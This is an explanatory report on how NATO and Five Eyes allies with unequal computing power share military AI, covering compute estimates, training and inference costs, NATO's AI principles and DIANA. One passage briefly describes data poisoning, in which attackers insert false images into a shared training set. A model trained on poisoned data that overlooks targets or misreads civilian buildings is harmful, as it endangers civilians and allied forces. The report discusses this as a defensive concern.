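# Sharing Military AI Within Alliances Whose Members Have Unequal Computing Power

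## What allied forces share and why unequal computing power matters

Sharing military AI within an alliance means giving other members access to AI software, the data it uses, the computers that run it, or only the results. Allied forces now use such software to merge reports from many sensors, draft plans and help commanders choose targets. A few members, above all the United States, hold most of the computing power and the strongest models. Members also keep secrets from one another despite their commitments to mutual defense.

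### A drone crosses a border

Suppose a ground microphone in one NATO country picks up a drone heading for the country next door. In May 2026 Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO deputy chief of staff, described the next steps, as Rozouvan reported in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*. Someone has to decide where the raw recording goes, and someone has to process it, which presumably means identifying the sound as a drone and estimating its position. The result may then have to reach the neighbouring country in time for a crew there to respond. Gent wants to shorten this chain so that AI and autonomous systems can do more of the work, and he confirmed that developers are building in large language models, AI that reads and writes text. NATO planned to try the sequence between at least two countries by the end of 2026.

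Allies have already tested the middle of the chain. In June 2026, American and European soldiers met in Wiesbaden, Germany, to try out a new data network. Within a week they had received Lithuanian radar data and sent it to Finnish equipment meant for platoon leaders, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), the US military's newspaper. The network serves the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, which uses AI and other new technology to offset Russia's advantages in troop numbers and speed. It is still a test network. *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for a first counter-drone capability.

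Participants compared the older way of sharing data to a telephone switchboard, where every system needs its own line to every other. Connecting fifty systems in pairs takes 1,225 links, while connecting each of them to one common network takes fifty. However, everyone then depends on whoever runs the common network. Here that was US Army Europe and Africa, whose engineers and data scientists had spent six months building it. Lithuania supplied data and Finland received a result through a network owned by the United States, the best-equipped ally.

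AI also has uses higher up, at headquarters. V Corps, a US Army headquarters working on the same initiative, wants software that sorts contributions from different staff sections into structured briefs and exchanges data with the Maven Smart System, a platform for displaying and analysing battlefield data that NATO also uses. DVIDS's *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, an account from the US military's own media service, says these tools give coalition partners a shared operational picture. Such software is a decision support system, which gathers, analyses and displays data to help commanders decide but does not decide for them.

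### What it takes to act together

The Lithuanians, Finns and Americans were trying to achieve interoperability, which NATO's *Interoperability* defines as the ability of allies to act together coherently, effectively and efficiently towards their objectives. Members can buy different equipment as long as it can connect and exchange data. NATO divides interoperability into technical, procedural, human and information dimensions, although a page by NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, lists only the first three.

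That page gives the example of a Norwegian radar working with a German air defence unit and a Dutch command post. Technical interoperability means that the radar's signal can reach the other two. Procedural interoperability means that all three follow compatible rules, for instance about who may give the order to fire. NATO writes many such rules into standardisation agreements, and Posey and Stenzel (2024), in *Technology and Trust*, counted 1,149 of these agreements on the official website. The information dimension requires the format, vocabulary and units of a message to mean the same thing at both ends. The human dimension is whether the Dutch officer understands the Norwegian report and believes it. Posey and Stenzel, two officers at the US Army War College, think the human dimension matters most and that only training together produces this understanding and trust.

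AI makes the information dimension in particular more important. A human analyst can usually guess that two allies have labelled the same vehicle differently, but software may treat the labels as two vehicles. Posey and Stenzel write that machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples, requires interoperable data, trained algorithms and computing power. Allies can make their data more interoperable by agreeing on formats, but agreement alone will not produce trained algorithms or computing power.

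This processing power, usually called compute, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. AI models need it for both training and inference. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) gives the example of software that finds surface-to-air missile sites in aerial photographs. During training, the model processes many pictures of known sites and other facilities until it can distinguish between them. Once in service, it analyses new pictures from aircraft and satellites and reports what it detects. Each such run is called inference.

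The difference between training and inference matters for an alliance because a country can have enough compute for one but not the other. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, takes an enormous amount of compute up front. Inference takes far less per answer, but every question requires more compute, and the computers have to be reachable during the fighting. An ally that cannot train a model can still run another owner's model if the owner hands it over. An ally that also lacks the compute to run the model has to send its questions to another country's computers or wait for that country to send answers.

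### NATO, the Five Eyes and AUKUS

NATO has 32 members and makes every decision by consensus. In the North Atlantic Council and every committee below it, members consult, without voting, until they reach a decision all can accept. NATO says the process is generally rapid because members talk constantly and know each other's positions in advance.

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their partnership grew from a 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence (intercepted communications and electronic emissions). According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022), Britain sponsored the entry of the other three, and no Australian prime minister saw the agreement until Gough Whitlam insisted on seeing it in 1973. Lin-Greenberg quotes the obligation to hand over raw intercepts "continuously, currently,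 and without request", which goes well beyond what most allies do for one another.

AUKUS joins three Five Eyes members: Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first pillar is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second is to develop advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. It moved slowly, and the partners did not announce its first "signature project" until 30 May 2026. The Australian Department of Defence says the project covers payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027.

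The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada belong to both NATO and the Five Eyes, so an American officer at a NATO headquarters may hold information that a British colleague is allowed to read but a German colleague is not. A trust tier is a group of countries that may all receive the same level of secret information. All of NATO is one tier, and the Five Eyes are a narrower one. Markings on each piece of information show which countries may receive it.

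### How AI strains an alliance

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, set out the fullest early argument that AI would make it harder for allies to fight together. The argument starts with burden-sharing, the division of military work among members. Some states have the money, engineers and flexible defence bureaucracies to adopt AI, and others do not. Lin-Greenberg rates the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany as well prepared, and Spain, Turkey and Montenegro as less so. At first this gap need not harm the alliance, because the better-prepared members can specialise in AI while the rest contribute something else. But if AI becomes necessary for fighting, the less-prepared members can do less, and the others have to do more and complain about it.

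A precedent for this inequality among allies is the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many NATO members had few precision-guided bombs or lacked crews trained to use them, and a handful of allies flew most of the campaign. The analogy is fair but limited, because a state can buy guided bombs and store them in its own depot, while its access to an AI model on someone else's servers can end overnight.

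Public opinion, as well as money, may explain part of the gap. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72 percent of Germans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. A government facing such opposition may decline to build military AI that it could afford, or refuse to let an ally use AI-enabled weapons from its territory.

The argument is strongest on data. Allies have long protected their secrets by sharing only finished intelligence, such as a briefing or a report, with the technical detail left out. An AI system may need far larger quantities of raw material, and raw imagery or intercepts can reveal how good the supplier's sensors are and where they fall short. So AI increases demand for the kind of sharing that governments like least. Past cases help explain their caution. During the Vietnam War, American officials held intelligence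 back from South Vietnam for fear that communist sympathisers would pass it on, and Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the campaign against the Islamic State to strike Kurdish forces in Syria.

Pooling data also gives an enemy more places to attack. In a technique called data poisoning, an attacker slips false images into a training set, which can teach a model to overlook military targets or to mistake civilian buildings for them. Some allies guard their networks less carefully than others, and an attacker will choose the easiest one to enter. The resulting errors then affect every member that uses the model.

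AI can also strain an alliance by leaving its members less time to talk, whether it helps them spot an enemy movement sooner or helps the enemy move sooner. NATO has faced this problem before. Until 1978, analysts expected 30 days' warning of a Soviet attack, which left allied leaders about a week to decide. As Soviet and allied forces improved, the expected warning fell to 14 days and the time to decide fell to four. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures on their own. Lin-Greenberg suggests a similar remedy for AI but admits that a commander given authority in advance may use force in a way the governments did not want.

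Allies may also disagree about whether to trust the software. In a 2018 survey, 43 percent of Turkish respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Japan. This is weak evidence, because the survey covered the general public, and officers who have trained with a system may think differently.

Finally, an adversary can use AI against the alliance. A deepfake, a synthetic recording that imitates a real person, could give false orders in a commander's voice or show a head of government doubting the alliance's value. In 2019 criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and talked an employee into transferring hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lin-Greenberg thinks multinational forces are more vulnerable to such deception than national ones, because their members know one another's habits less well and so are less likely to notice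 that an order sounds wrong.

Much of this argument rests on analogies with earlier wars, and Lin-Greenberg presents it as a framework for others to test. The Wiesbaden trial is some evidence that allies can overcome the technical obstacles quickly when one of them builds the network for the rest. It is weaker evidence about the political obstacles, because neighbours on a threatened border have strong reasons to share radar data but less reason to share intercepted signals.

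A year later, in *The Path of Least Resistance*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Konaev and Chahal (2021) gave a similar warning about the United States' lead over its allies. Because the allies start behind, they will not adopt military AI at the same rate or on the same scale, which could create new coordination problems and worsen old ones. Konaev and Chahal recommend starting with logistics, such as predicting when vehicles will need repair. Much of that work happens away from combat, commercial software already does something similar, and mistakes do less harm. Smaller allies with good engineers could also make a real contribution.

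Some officials expect the opposite effect, that AI will hold coalitions together. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports the view of Marco Criscuolo, a NATO digital policy official, that nobody can coordinate operations in real time across five domains, several levels of command and five levels of classification without AI. He also argues that AI might eventually translate between national standards, so that allies could spend less on making them uniform. Airis Rikveilis, national security adviser to Latvia's prime minister, added that modern technology can give small states advantages out of proportion to their size. Both officials have a stake in the outcome, but their forecasts are plausible and fit Lin-Greenberg's own observation that Estonia, a very small ally, won a leading role in NATO's cyber doctrine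 through expertise. The benefit still depends on access, because translation between standards would itself be an AI service that someone has to host.

### Unequal means and unequal trust

Allies are unequal in two ways that discussions of the gap between them often conflate: means (compute, models, engineers and money) and trust (who may see whose secrets). Konaev and Chahal list the technology gap and the sensitivity of national security data as separate barriers within NATO, and they are right to, because the two do not affect the same countries.

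Computing power and access to shared intelligence are separate advantages for an ally. Lin-Greenberg places Germany among the "haves", with a strong technology sector and the money to buy what it needs, but Germany is not in the Five Eyes, and more chips would not get it the intercepts that Australia receives as a member. Australia's signals intelligence agency acknowledges that the technology, expertise and reach it gains from the partnership would have been difficult to achieve alone, but membership does not provide Australia with a data centre. In Lin-Greenberg's account, Turkey is at a disadvantage in both respects.

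Money, hardware or access to a shared cloud can narrow a gap in means, while a gap in trust calls for agreements, security controls and a record of keeping to them. But narrowing a gap in means can create a problem of trust. An ally that borrows computing power may have to place its own data on the lender's machines, in which case the weaker party has to trust the stronger one. Konaev and Chahal found this worry in Europe well before the present generation of models, among the experts behind France's AI strategy, who wanted control over data so that Europe would not become a "digital colony" of American and Chinese companies.

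## Measuring the gap and finding which tasks need large computing power

In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told a cybersecurity summit in Washington that the NATO and Five Eyes allies "don't have the resources that we do" and also lack American experience and scale. His office is helping them avoid mistakes that the Pentagon made, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026).

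Stanley's quoted remarks contain no figures, but The Next Web adds that the Pentagon had committed roughly $800 million through contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It also says that no European defence ministry has an AI budget on that scale, which may be too strong. France announced in March 2024 that it would move €2 billion of its 2024–2030 defence budget to AI, as reported in C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024). The United States is still well ahead, because the French sum is less than €300 million a year and the four contracts are only part of what the Pentagon spends. But budgets are a poor guide to what a force can run, and counting chips is more direct.

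### Computing power by country

The most recent estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The other allies share the remaining fifth or less with the Gulf states, India and the rest of the world.

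Epoch AI can make this estimate because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records show where the chips go next. The records are less reliable for later shipments. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

The best figures for Europe come from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that in 2025 the European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute and the United States had about 75 percent. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia and Italy have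 no publicly known major AI site in operation.

Most of Europe's capacity is in the Nordic countries, all of which belong to NATO. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, projects that the continent will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and that France will hold 37 percent of European capacity by 2031. The forecast relies on public announcements of sites of at least 10 megawatts. It will be too high if companies do not build what they have announced, and too low if ordinary data centres also contain AI chips.

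Older figures for individual countries are less complete. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in Epoch AI's list of large chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Germany and France played marginal roles, as did the United Kingdom, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But the list, described in *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance, and some companies and sectors report more than others. The computing power in a newer list of the largest AI data centres is equivalent to about 27 percent of that in service worldwide, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), but the list includes sites still under construction.

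Counting data centres is a worse measure, because it doesn't show how many of them contain AI chips. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country (Euronews, 2026). All of these figures also go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, so an ally that built nothing for a year would lose more than two-thirds of its share of the global total.

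The location of AI chips also differs from their ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Owners and users can differ too, because most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An American company's data centre in Norway adds to Norway's total on a map and to America's total in a list of owners, but neither total shows whether the Norwegian army could use the machines in a war. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) makes the general point that a government does not gain control by hosting an activity or by being home to the company behind it.

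### Defence supercomputers

Public figures on computing power largely omit military machines. The best-known one in Europe is Asgard, a classified French supercomputer for AI. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered it from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and France's Orange for a site at Mont-Valérien, near Paris. It has run under full French control since September 2025, although its chips come from the American company Nvidia, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. The ministry calls it the most powerful classified AI machine in Europe, but outsiders cannot verify this because the armed forces minister declined to disclose its capacity.

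Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race* reports that France's Asgard sits on a network with no outside connection, so engineers with security clearance can train models on raw radar, sonar and video recordings that may not leave the building. The Pentagon instead spreads its work over several large computing centres and classified commercial clouds, which gives it more room to expand but makes its total capacity hard to estimate.

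Germany's Jupiter, a civilian machine with 24,000 Nvidia chips (Robotics and Automation News, 2025), gives some sense of scale. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips of a newer type by December 2025.

### The cost of training and of answering

Whether such differences matter depends on the work. Two standard estimates are enough for a rough answer. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also has to work out how to change every parameter, which costs about twice as much again. This gives:

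- inference: operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed
- training: operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a defence ministry runs a model with 70 billion parameters on chips that each deliver 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It has 10,000 users who each make 20 requests a day, and each request uses 3,000 tokens, counting question and answer together, for a total of 600 million tokens a day. At 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, this takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. One chip can do about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, so the ministry needs about three chips on average. If peak demand is ten times the average, it needs about 30.

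Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips would need about 243 days. That much computation would serve the ministry's 10,000 users for roughly 205 years.

AI agents change this result because they work through a task in many steps and run the model again at each one, so they can use far more tokens than a person asking a question. If agents raise the ministry's use a hundredfold, average demand rises to about 320 chips and demand at a tenfold peak to about 3,200, more than the training run used. Such demand may be one reason even the Pentagon worries about its supply of compute. Stanley told DefenseScoop that the only thing keeping him awake was making sure American forces never run out of it.

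These numbers are rough, and the estimate for serving users is probably low. Chips usually perform fewer useful operations when generating answers than when training models, and very long documents require extra computation. However, many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation they need. Even if the ministry needed ten times as many chips for ordinary requests, it would need only about 30 on average, which any NATO member could afford.

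By the same arithmetic, training is sometimes feasible. If Jupiter's chips worked at the assumed rate, the whole machine could train the 70-billion-parameter model in about ten days. A model that needed a hundred times as much computation would occupy Jupiter for almost three years, but 100,000 chips of the same speed could train it in eight months. Adapting an existing model takes far less computation. Further training on a billion tokens of military text would take 16 chips about a day.

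An ally with little compute is therefore at a serious disadvantage if it wants to build a frontier model or run large numbers of agents, but much less so if its staff only want to query a model it already has. Getting the model is a separate problem, since the country that controls it may restrict its export.

### Memory, electricity, people and links

Chips also need enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, the example model takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers can shrink the model to about 35 gigabytes by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality, but that is still too much for most laptops.

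Memory speed also matters, because the chip must read all the model's parameters to produce each new token. If engineers shrink the model to 70 gigabytes and run it on a chip that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, a single user would get about 43 tokens a second, although the chip could do the arithmetic for more than 2,000. Large data centres avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. A brigade headquarters with one server and five users cannot do this nearly as well.

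Abilene has a little over 2 kilowatts of capacity per chip. At that rate, the three chips for ordinary requests would need about 6 kilowatts, which a small generator can supply, while 320 chips for agents would need about 650 kilowatts. For large sites, the delay in getting power can matter more than its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $543 million over its lifetime, while doubling electricity prices costs it $441 million. Such a project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, and Germany is the slowest of the ten countries they compared. Their model describes commercial sites, and a government in a hurry might give its own project priority.

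People are scarce too. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces reported that its AI agency was about to take on its hundredth engineer, ahead of schedule, but that is still a small team for all the armed forces of one of Europe's main military powers. Having the most chips doesn't solve every problem either. MeriTalk reported that Stanley, at the same summit where he compared the allies with the United States, listed obstacles inside his own department, including policy, outdated data infrastructure and poorly labelled data.

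Finally, troops need a connection to the computers. A request of 3,000 tokens is about 12 kilobytes of text and can pass over a slow radio link. A drone sending video at 4 megabits a second produces 1.8 gigabytes an hour, and an enemy who jams the link stops all of it. Software that processes live video therefore has to run close to the camera, however much compute the country has at home.

### Where common tasks can run

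The table sorts four common tasks by where a force could run them.

| Task | Where it can run | Main limit | Effect of scarce national compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection on a drone | On the drone | Weight, battery and heat | Small |
| Translation | Laptop or local server | Memory, and too few examples of rarer languages and military terms | Small |
| Intelligence fusion | Server room at a headquarters, or a national data centre | Access to secret data, and links to the sensors | Moderate, and larger if agents do the work |
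| Campaign planning | Headquarters server for a draft; large data centre for comparing many options | Number of chips available at short notice | Large when time is short |

A compact detection model needs about 10 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that is roughly a thousandth of what one chip in the earlier example can do, so a small processor on the drone can run it. Translation is nearly as easy, because a model with 3 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

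Intelligence fusion, which combines reports from many sources into one picture, is harder to categorize by how much computing power it needs. A language model can routinely merge a few hundred text reports. Searching days of video from dozens of aircraft takes much more computation, and the data may be too secret to process on the nearest suitable computer.

Campaign planning varies even more. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that the French armed forces already use models from Mistral, a French company, to plan naval missions and draft arms contracts, so a force does not need an American model to get help with a plan. The demand for computing power comes from comparing many plans quickly. Suppose a staff sets 1,000 agents to work on different options and each processes 10 million tokens. Finishing in a day would take about 54 chips of the kind in the example,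 and finishing within an hour would take about 1,300. An ally could own enough compute for normal days and still run short in a crisis, when its neighbours are likely to need extra capacity too.

### Can Ukraine's approach make up for scarce compute?

Ukraine is the usual counter-example to Stanley's argument. It has a fraction of the Five Eyes countries' resources, yet according to The Next Web, it has shown over three years that cheap autonomous systems, improved every few weeks, can have a significant effect on the battlefield. The article suggests that smaller budgets can even help, because a government not committed to one long programme can replace a system sooner.

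A detection model for a drone is small, and retraining it on new pictures takes little compute, so a country without large data centres can update its models often. It does need a supply of new pictures, which Ukraine has. Ukrainian drone crews film real vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and in bad weather, and they soon find out when a model has failed. France built Asgard partly to make use of this kind of material. Army Recognition explains that a model that has to work in fog or rough seas should be trained on raw recordings of those conditions, because tidy samples will not prepare it. An ally at peace has far fewer such recordings and cannot get them by buying more chips.

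But there is little evidence that this makes up for scarce compute. The Next Web gives no measurements and says it is unclear whether the approach can compete with America's advantage. Ukraine's drones have also succeeded because of cheap mass production, skilled pilots and the urgency of a war for survival, so it is hard to say how much the onboard AI contributed. Ukraine has also relied on large computers, through the cloud services and data analysis software that American companies have supplied since 2022. Small models often start from larger ones that somebody else trained at great expense, so quick adaptation can depend on compute that the adapter's own figures do not include.

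Coordinating a whole campaign probably takes more computing power than recognising a tank. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research centre, cites the war in Ukraine as an example of how AI is spreading in combat, but concludes that European allies need their own advanced models to coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace without the United States. This judgement about Europe's future needs has not been tested in war, but it is plausible because such coordination involves long documents, many sources and large numbers of agents, which all increase the computing power required. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that an ally with few chips can field useful AI at the front, but much weaker evidence that the same ally could run a large headquarters on AI without borrowing computing power.

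## Agreeing common rules and developing tools together: NATO's AI strategy and DIANA

An ally that borrows another country's AI model also takes on the choices its developers made about data, testing and human control. NATO members have had common rules for such choices since 21 October 2021, when their defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy. The full strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out, so outsiders know it from an official summary.

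In that summary, NATO sets four aims: to encourage responsible use of AI, to speed up its adoption and make allied systems more interoperable, to protect allied AI and the ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use by others. Members also promised to cooperate on "any matters relating to AI for transatlantic defence and security", but this broad promise does not oblige anyone to hand over a model, data or computing power. The most specific commitment is to six principles of responsible use, which cover every kind of AI that members or NATO bodies develop or consider deploying, at each stage of its life.

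### Six principles of responsible use

The table applies the principles to Lin-Greenberg's example of software that finds missile sites in aerial photographs. The practical consequences are illustrations, because NATO's summary gives little more detail than the middle column.

| Principle | What members commit to | Practical consequence for the missile-site software |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies | Each country's lawyers check whether its forces may use the detections to choose targets |
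| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgement and care, and keep clear human responsibility | A named officer answers for a strike on a site that the software found |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and open to review | Operators record the photograph and the model version behind each detection, so that investigators can retrace a mistake |
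| Reliability | Define what the AI is for, and test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life | A force that tested the model on desert photographs tests it again before using it in Norwegian snow |
| Governability | Watch for unintended behaviour and be able to switch the system off | A headquarters can disconnect the model and return to human analysts |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to reduce unintended bias in software and data | Developers check whether the model mistakes one region's civilian buildings for military ones more often than another's |

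Words such as "appropriate" leave members a lot of room for interpretation. One ally may require an officer to confirm every detection while another lets an officer approve fifty at a time, and both can argue that they used appropriate care.

The principles are also harder to follow for an ally that borrows its AI. If the owner shares neither the model nor its training images, the borrower cannot check the images for bias, can test the software only from the outside, and has to rely partly on the owner's account of how the model works. The gap in resources described in the previous section therefore also limits how well a member can check its own compliance.

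### What the 2024 revision added

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. ChatGPT had been released since the first strategy, and the revision made generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, a top priority, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The four aims barely changed and the six principles stayed the same, but NATO now wanted the new technologies in use "as soon as possible" where applicable.

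Several of the revision's nine intended outcomes go beyond general aims. Members are to take "measurable steps" to build AI into their forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance sets targets for each member's forces and reviews progress. NATO also wants growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance, more staff who understand AI, and an alliance-wide AI testing arrangement that draws on DIANA's test centres. In 2021, NATO wrote only that national test centres "could support" its ambitions.

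In some of the additions, NATO warns that opponents could use AI-generated disinformation to influence elections and divide allied societies. It also lists problems that merit its attention, including a possible shortage of good public data for training models and the demands of compute-intensive AI, particularly for energy. However, none of the nine outcomes is about sharing compute or helping members who have little of it. NATO therefore acknowledges part of the problem of unequal means, but the published strategy doesn't assign anyone to solve it.

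### The review board and its certification standard

Principles this general are of little use to engineers, so in October 2022 defence ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn them into practical guidance. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board is meant to produce toolkits for responsible AI, guide NATO's own bodies in using them, and give member countries a place to compare practices.

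The main product was to be a certification standard. The board began work on it at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) said it would be user-friendly, include quality controls and be due by the end of that year. NATO planned a process standard, which sets out the steps a project team must follow, such as defining the software's purpose and keeping test results. A product standard would set a level of performance that the software must reach. A certificate under NATO's planned standard could therefore show that developers had worked carefully, but it would not by itself show that their model could do a specific task, such as finding a missile site in fog.

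Almost three years after the deadline, there is no public sign that the board has finished. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), an overview updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work on the standard as a milestone, but not its publication. NATO may have a version for internal use, since its slides from May 2024 present assessments and toolkits as part of the board's work (NATO, 2024). A small company hoping to sell to several allies still has little public guidance beyond the six principles and a summary of the board's mandate.

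Even a finished standard would bind only NATO's own commands, agencies and other bodies. Project leaders in these bodies must also periodically assess themselves against the principles, and NATO has promised to assess risks or impacts before it deploys AI. Member governments can choose whether to use the toolkits, but they remain bound by national and international law, which the strategy expressly leaves unchanged. The principles are a political commitment, and a government that breaks it faces no penalty.

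Reynolds and Atalan criticise this arrangement in *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS. They argue that each principle needs detailed guidance, and that standards are hard to agree on because members differ in their ethical views, sense of threat and infrastructure. The alliance also has no way to enforce standards for AI.

Voluntary rules can reasonably be defended. NATO could not impose a binding standard without the consent of all 32 members, and negotiating one might take years. Under its mandate, the board must also avoid unnecessary barriers to adoption. Strict certification might even widen the gap between members, because those with the fewest engineers would struggle most with the paperwork. But voluntary rules do little to build trust. A Dutch officer who receives a detection from another country's software cannot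 tell from that country's signature on the strategy whether anyone tested the software properly.

### How DIANA supports new products

NATO members also set up the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) to help produce software and other technology. It gives companies money, advice and access to test sites to develop products with both civilian and military uses. Leaders agreed to launch DIANA in 2021, and it became a NATO body in July 2023. Its headquarters are in London, and it has regional offices in Tallinn, Estonia, and Halifax, Canada. Member governments fund DIANA, which spent €24.5 million in 2024, up from €9.4 million in 2023. AI is only one of its fields; others include biotechnology, communications and space.

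The process starts with a challenge, a published description of a military problem that companies offer to solve. Members approve DIANA's overall direction, and a DIANA challenge manager designs a programme around one of its priorities. Under DIANA's charter, the manager may run the programme only if several allies, or NATO itself, are likely to adopt the results, and if the products are likely to succeed commercially. DIANA set ten challenges for 2026. In June it announced six more for 2027, including one on sensors and data processing for intelligence and surveillance.

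Companies from across the alliance can apply to NATO's DIANA, but universities and non-profit groups cannot. DIANA asks applicants who owns and controls them, and it accepts only technology at readiness level 4 or above, which roughly means it has worked in a laboratory. Evaluators first score a short proposal on technical merit. Companies that pass submit a longer proposal, which evaluators also judge on military relevance and business prospects. The remaining companies then present their ideas online to an expert panel.

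Each company that wins a place in DIANA's annual programme receives €100,000 and six months of support from mentors, investors and military users. The 2026 companies joined one of 16 accelerator sites and could use more than 200 test centres, according to Science|Business's *Innovators hope NATO’s Diana scheme will open doors*. After the six months, they compete for places on the Mission Track, where they can receive up to €300,000 more to demonstrate their products and find buyers. DIANA takes no shares in the companies in return.

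| Programme year | Proposals | Companies chosen | Companies that advanced to the larger grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (pilot) | More than 1,300 | 44 | 10 |
| 2025 | More than 2,600 | 73 | 14 |
| 2026 | 3,680 | 150 | 15 |

DSEI Gateway, a defence trade news service, reported the number of proposals for 2026. DIANA has added places in the entry stage of its programme much faster than in the later stage, so a company's chance of advancing has fallen from almost one in four to one in ten.

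The last step is largely outside DIANA's control, because each defence ministry buys its own equipment. DIANA helps all participants find a route to military users, and its Rapid Adoption Service can make companies eligible for follow-on contracts. NATO has also tried to get governments to buy faster. In 2025, leaders endorsed a plan to adopt new products and integrate them into the armed forces within 24 months, and in July 2026 NATO began testing a catalogue of products that ministries could buy.

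DIANA also has a faster route for urgent needs, called dynamic challenges, in which companies skip the accelerator because their products should already be mature. In July 2026, NATO DIANA and Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, chose ten companies to build planning and decision tools for NATO's version of the Maven Smart System. Each company receives €100,000 and must demonstrate its tool by December 2026. NATO commands will then judge whether the tool could be useful.

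It is much harder to find out how many products have reached soldiers. When NATO DIANA (2026) announced the full Mission Track group in September, it wrote that the fifteen companies were already working with militaries and defence industry. Neither that announcement nor NATO's November overview states how many products armed forces have adopted. Working with a military can mean anything from a meeting to a contract, so although the published numbers are good evidence that companies want to take part, they only weakly support the claim that DIANA changes what allied forces use.

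### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NATO Innovation Fund, which is separate from DIANA, also supports young technology companies. It is a €1 billion venture capital fund, so it buys stakes in companies and hopes to profit when they grow, whereas DIANA gives them money and keeps no stake. Twenty-four NATO members have put money into the fund, but the United States has not. The fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) covers technologies for defence, security and resilience that also have civilian uses, and the fund considers safety, security and responsible development when it decides whether to invest.

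A DIANA grant can pay for a company's early trial. An investor can later provide the much larger sums needed to hire staff and start production, but will expect some control or a return.

### DIANA's effect on the gap between members

The companies in DIANA's 2026 group come from 24 of NATO's 32 members (NATO DIANA, 2025), so eight members have none. The fifteen companies on the Mission Track come from ten countries, a fairly wide spread for so small a group. But these totals count a country with one company the same as a country with thirty. DIANA's published selection criteria also give no preference to companies from less-prepared members, so countries with many strong start-ups will probably win more places. DIANA has a good reason to avoid a national quota, which could leave soldiers with worse products.

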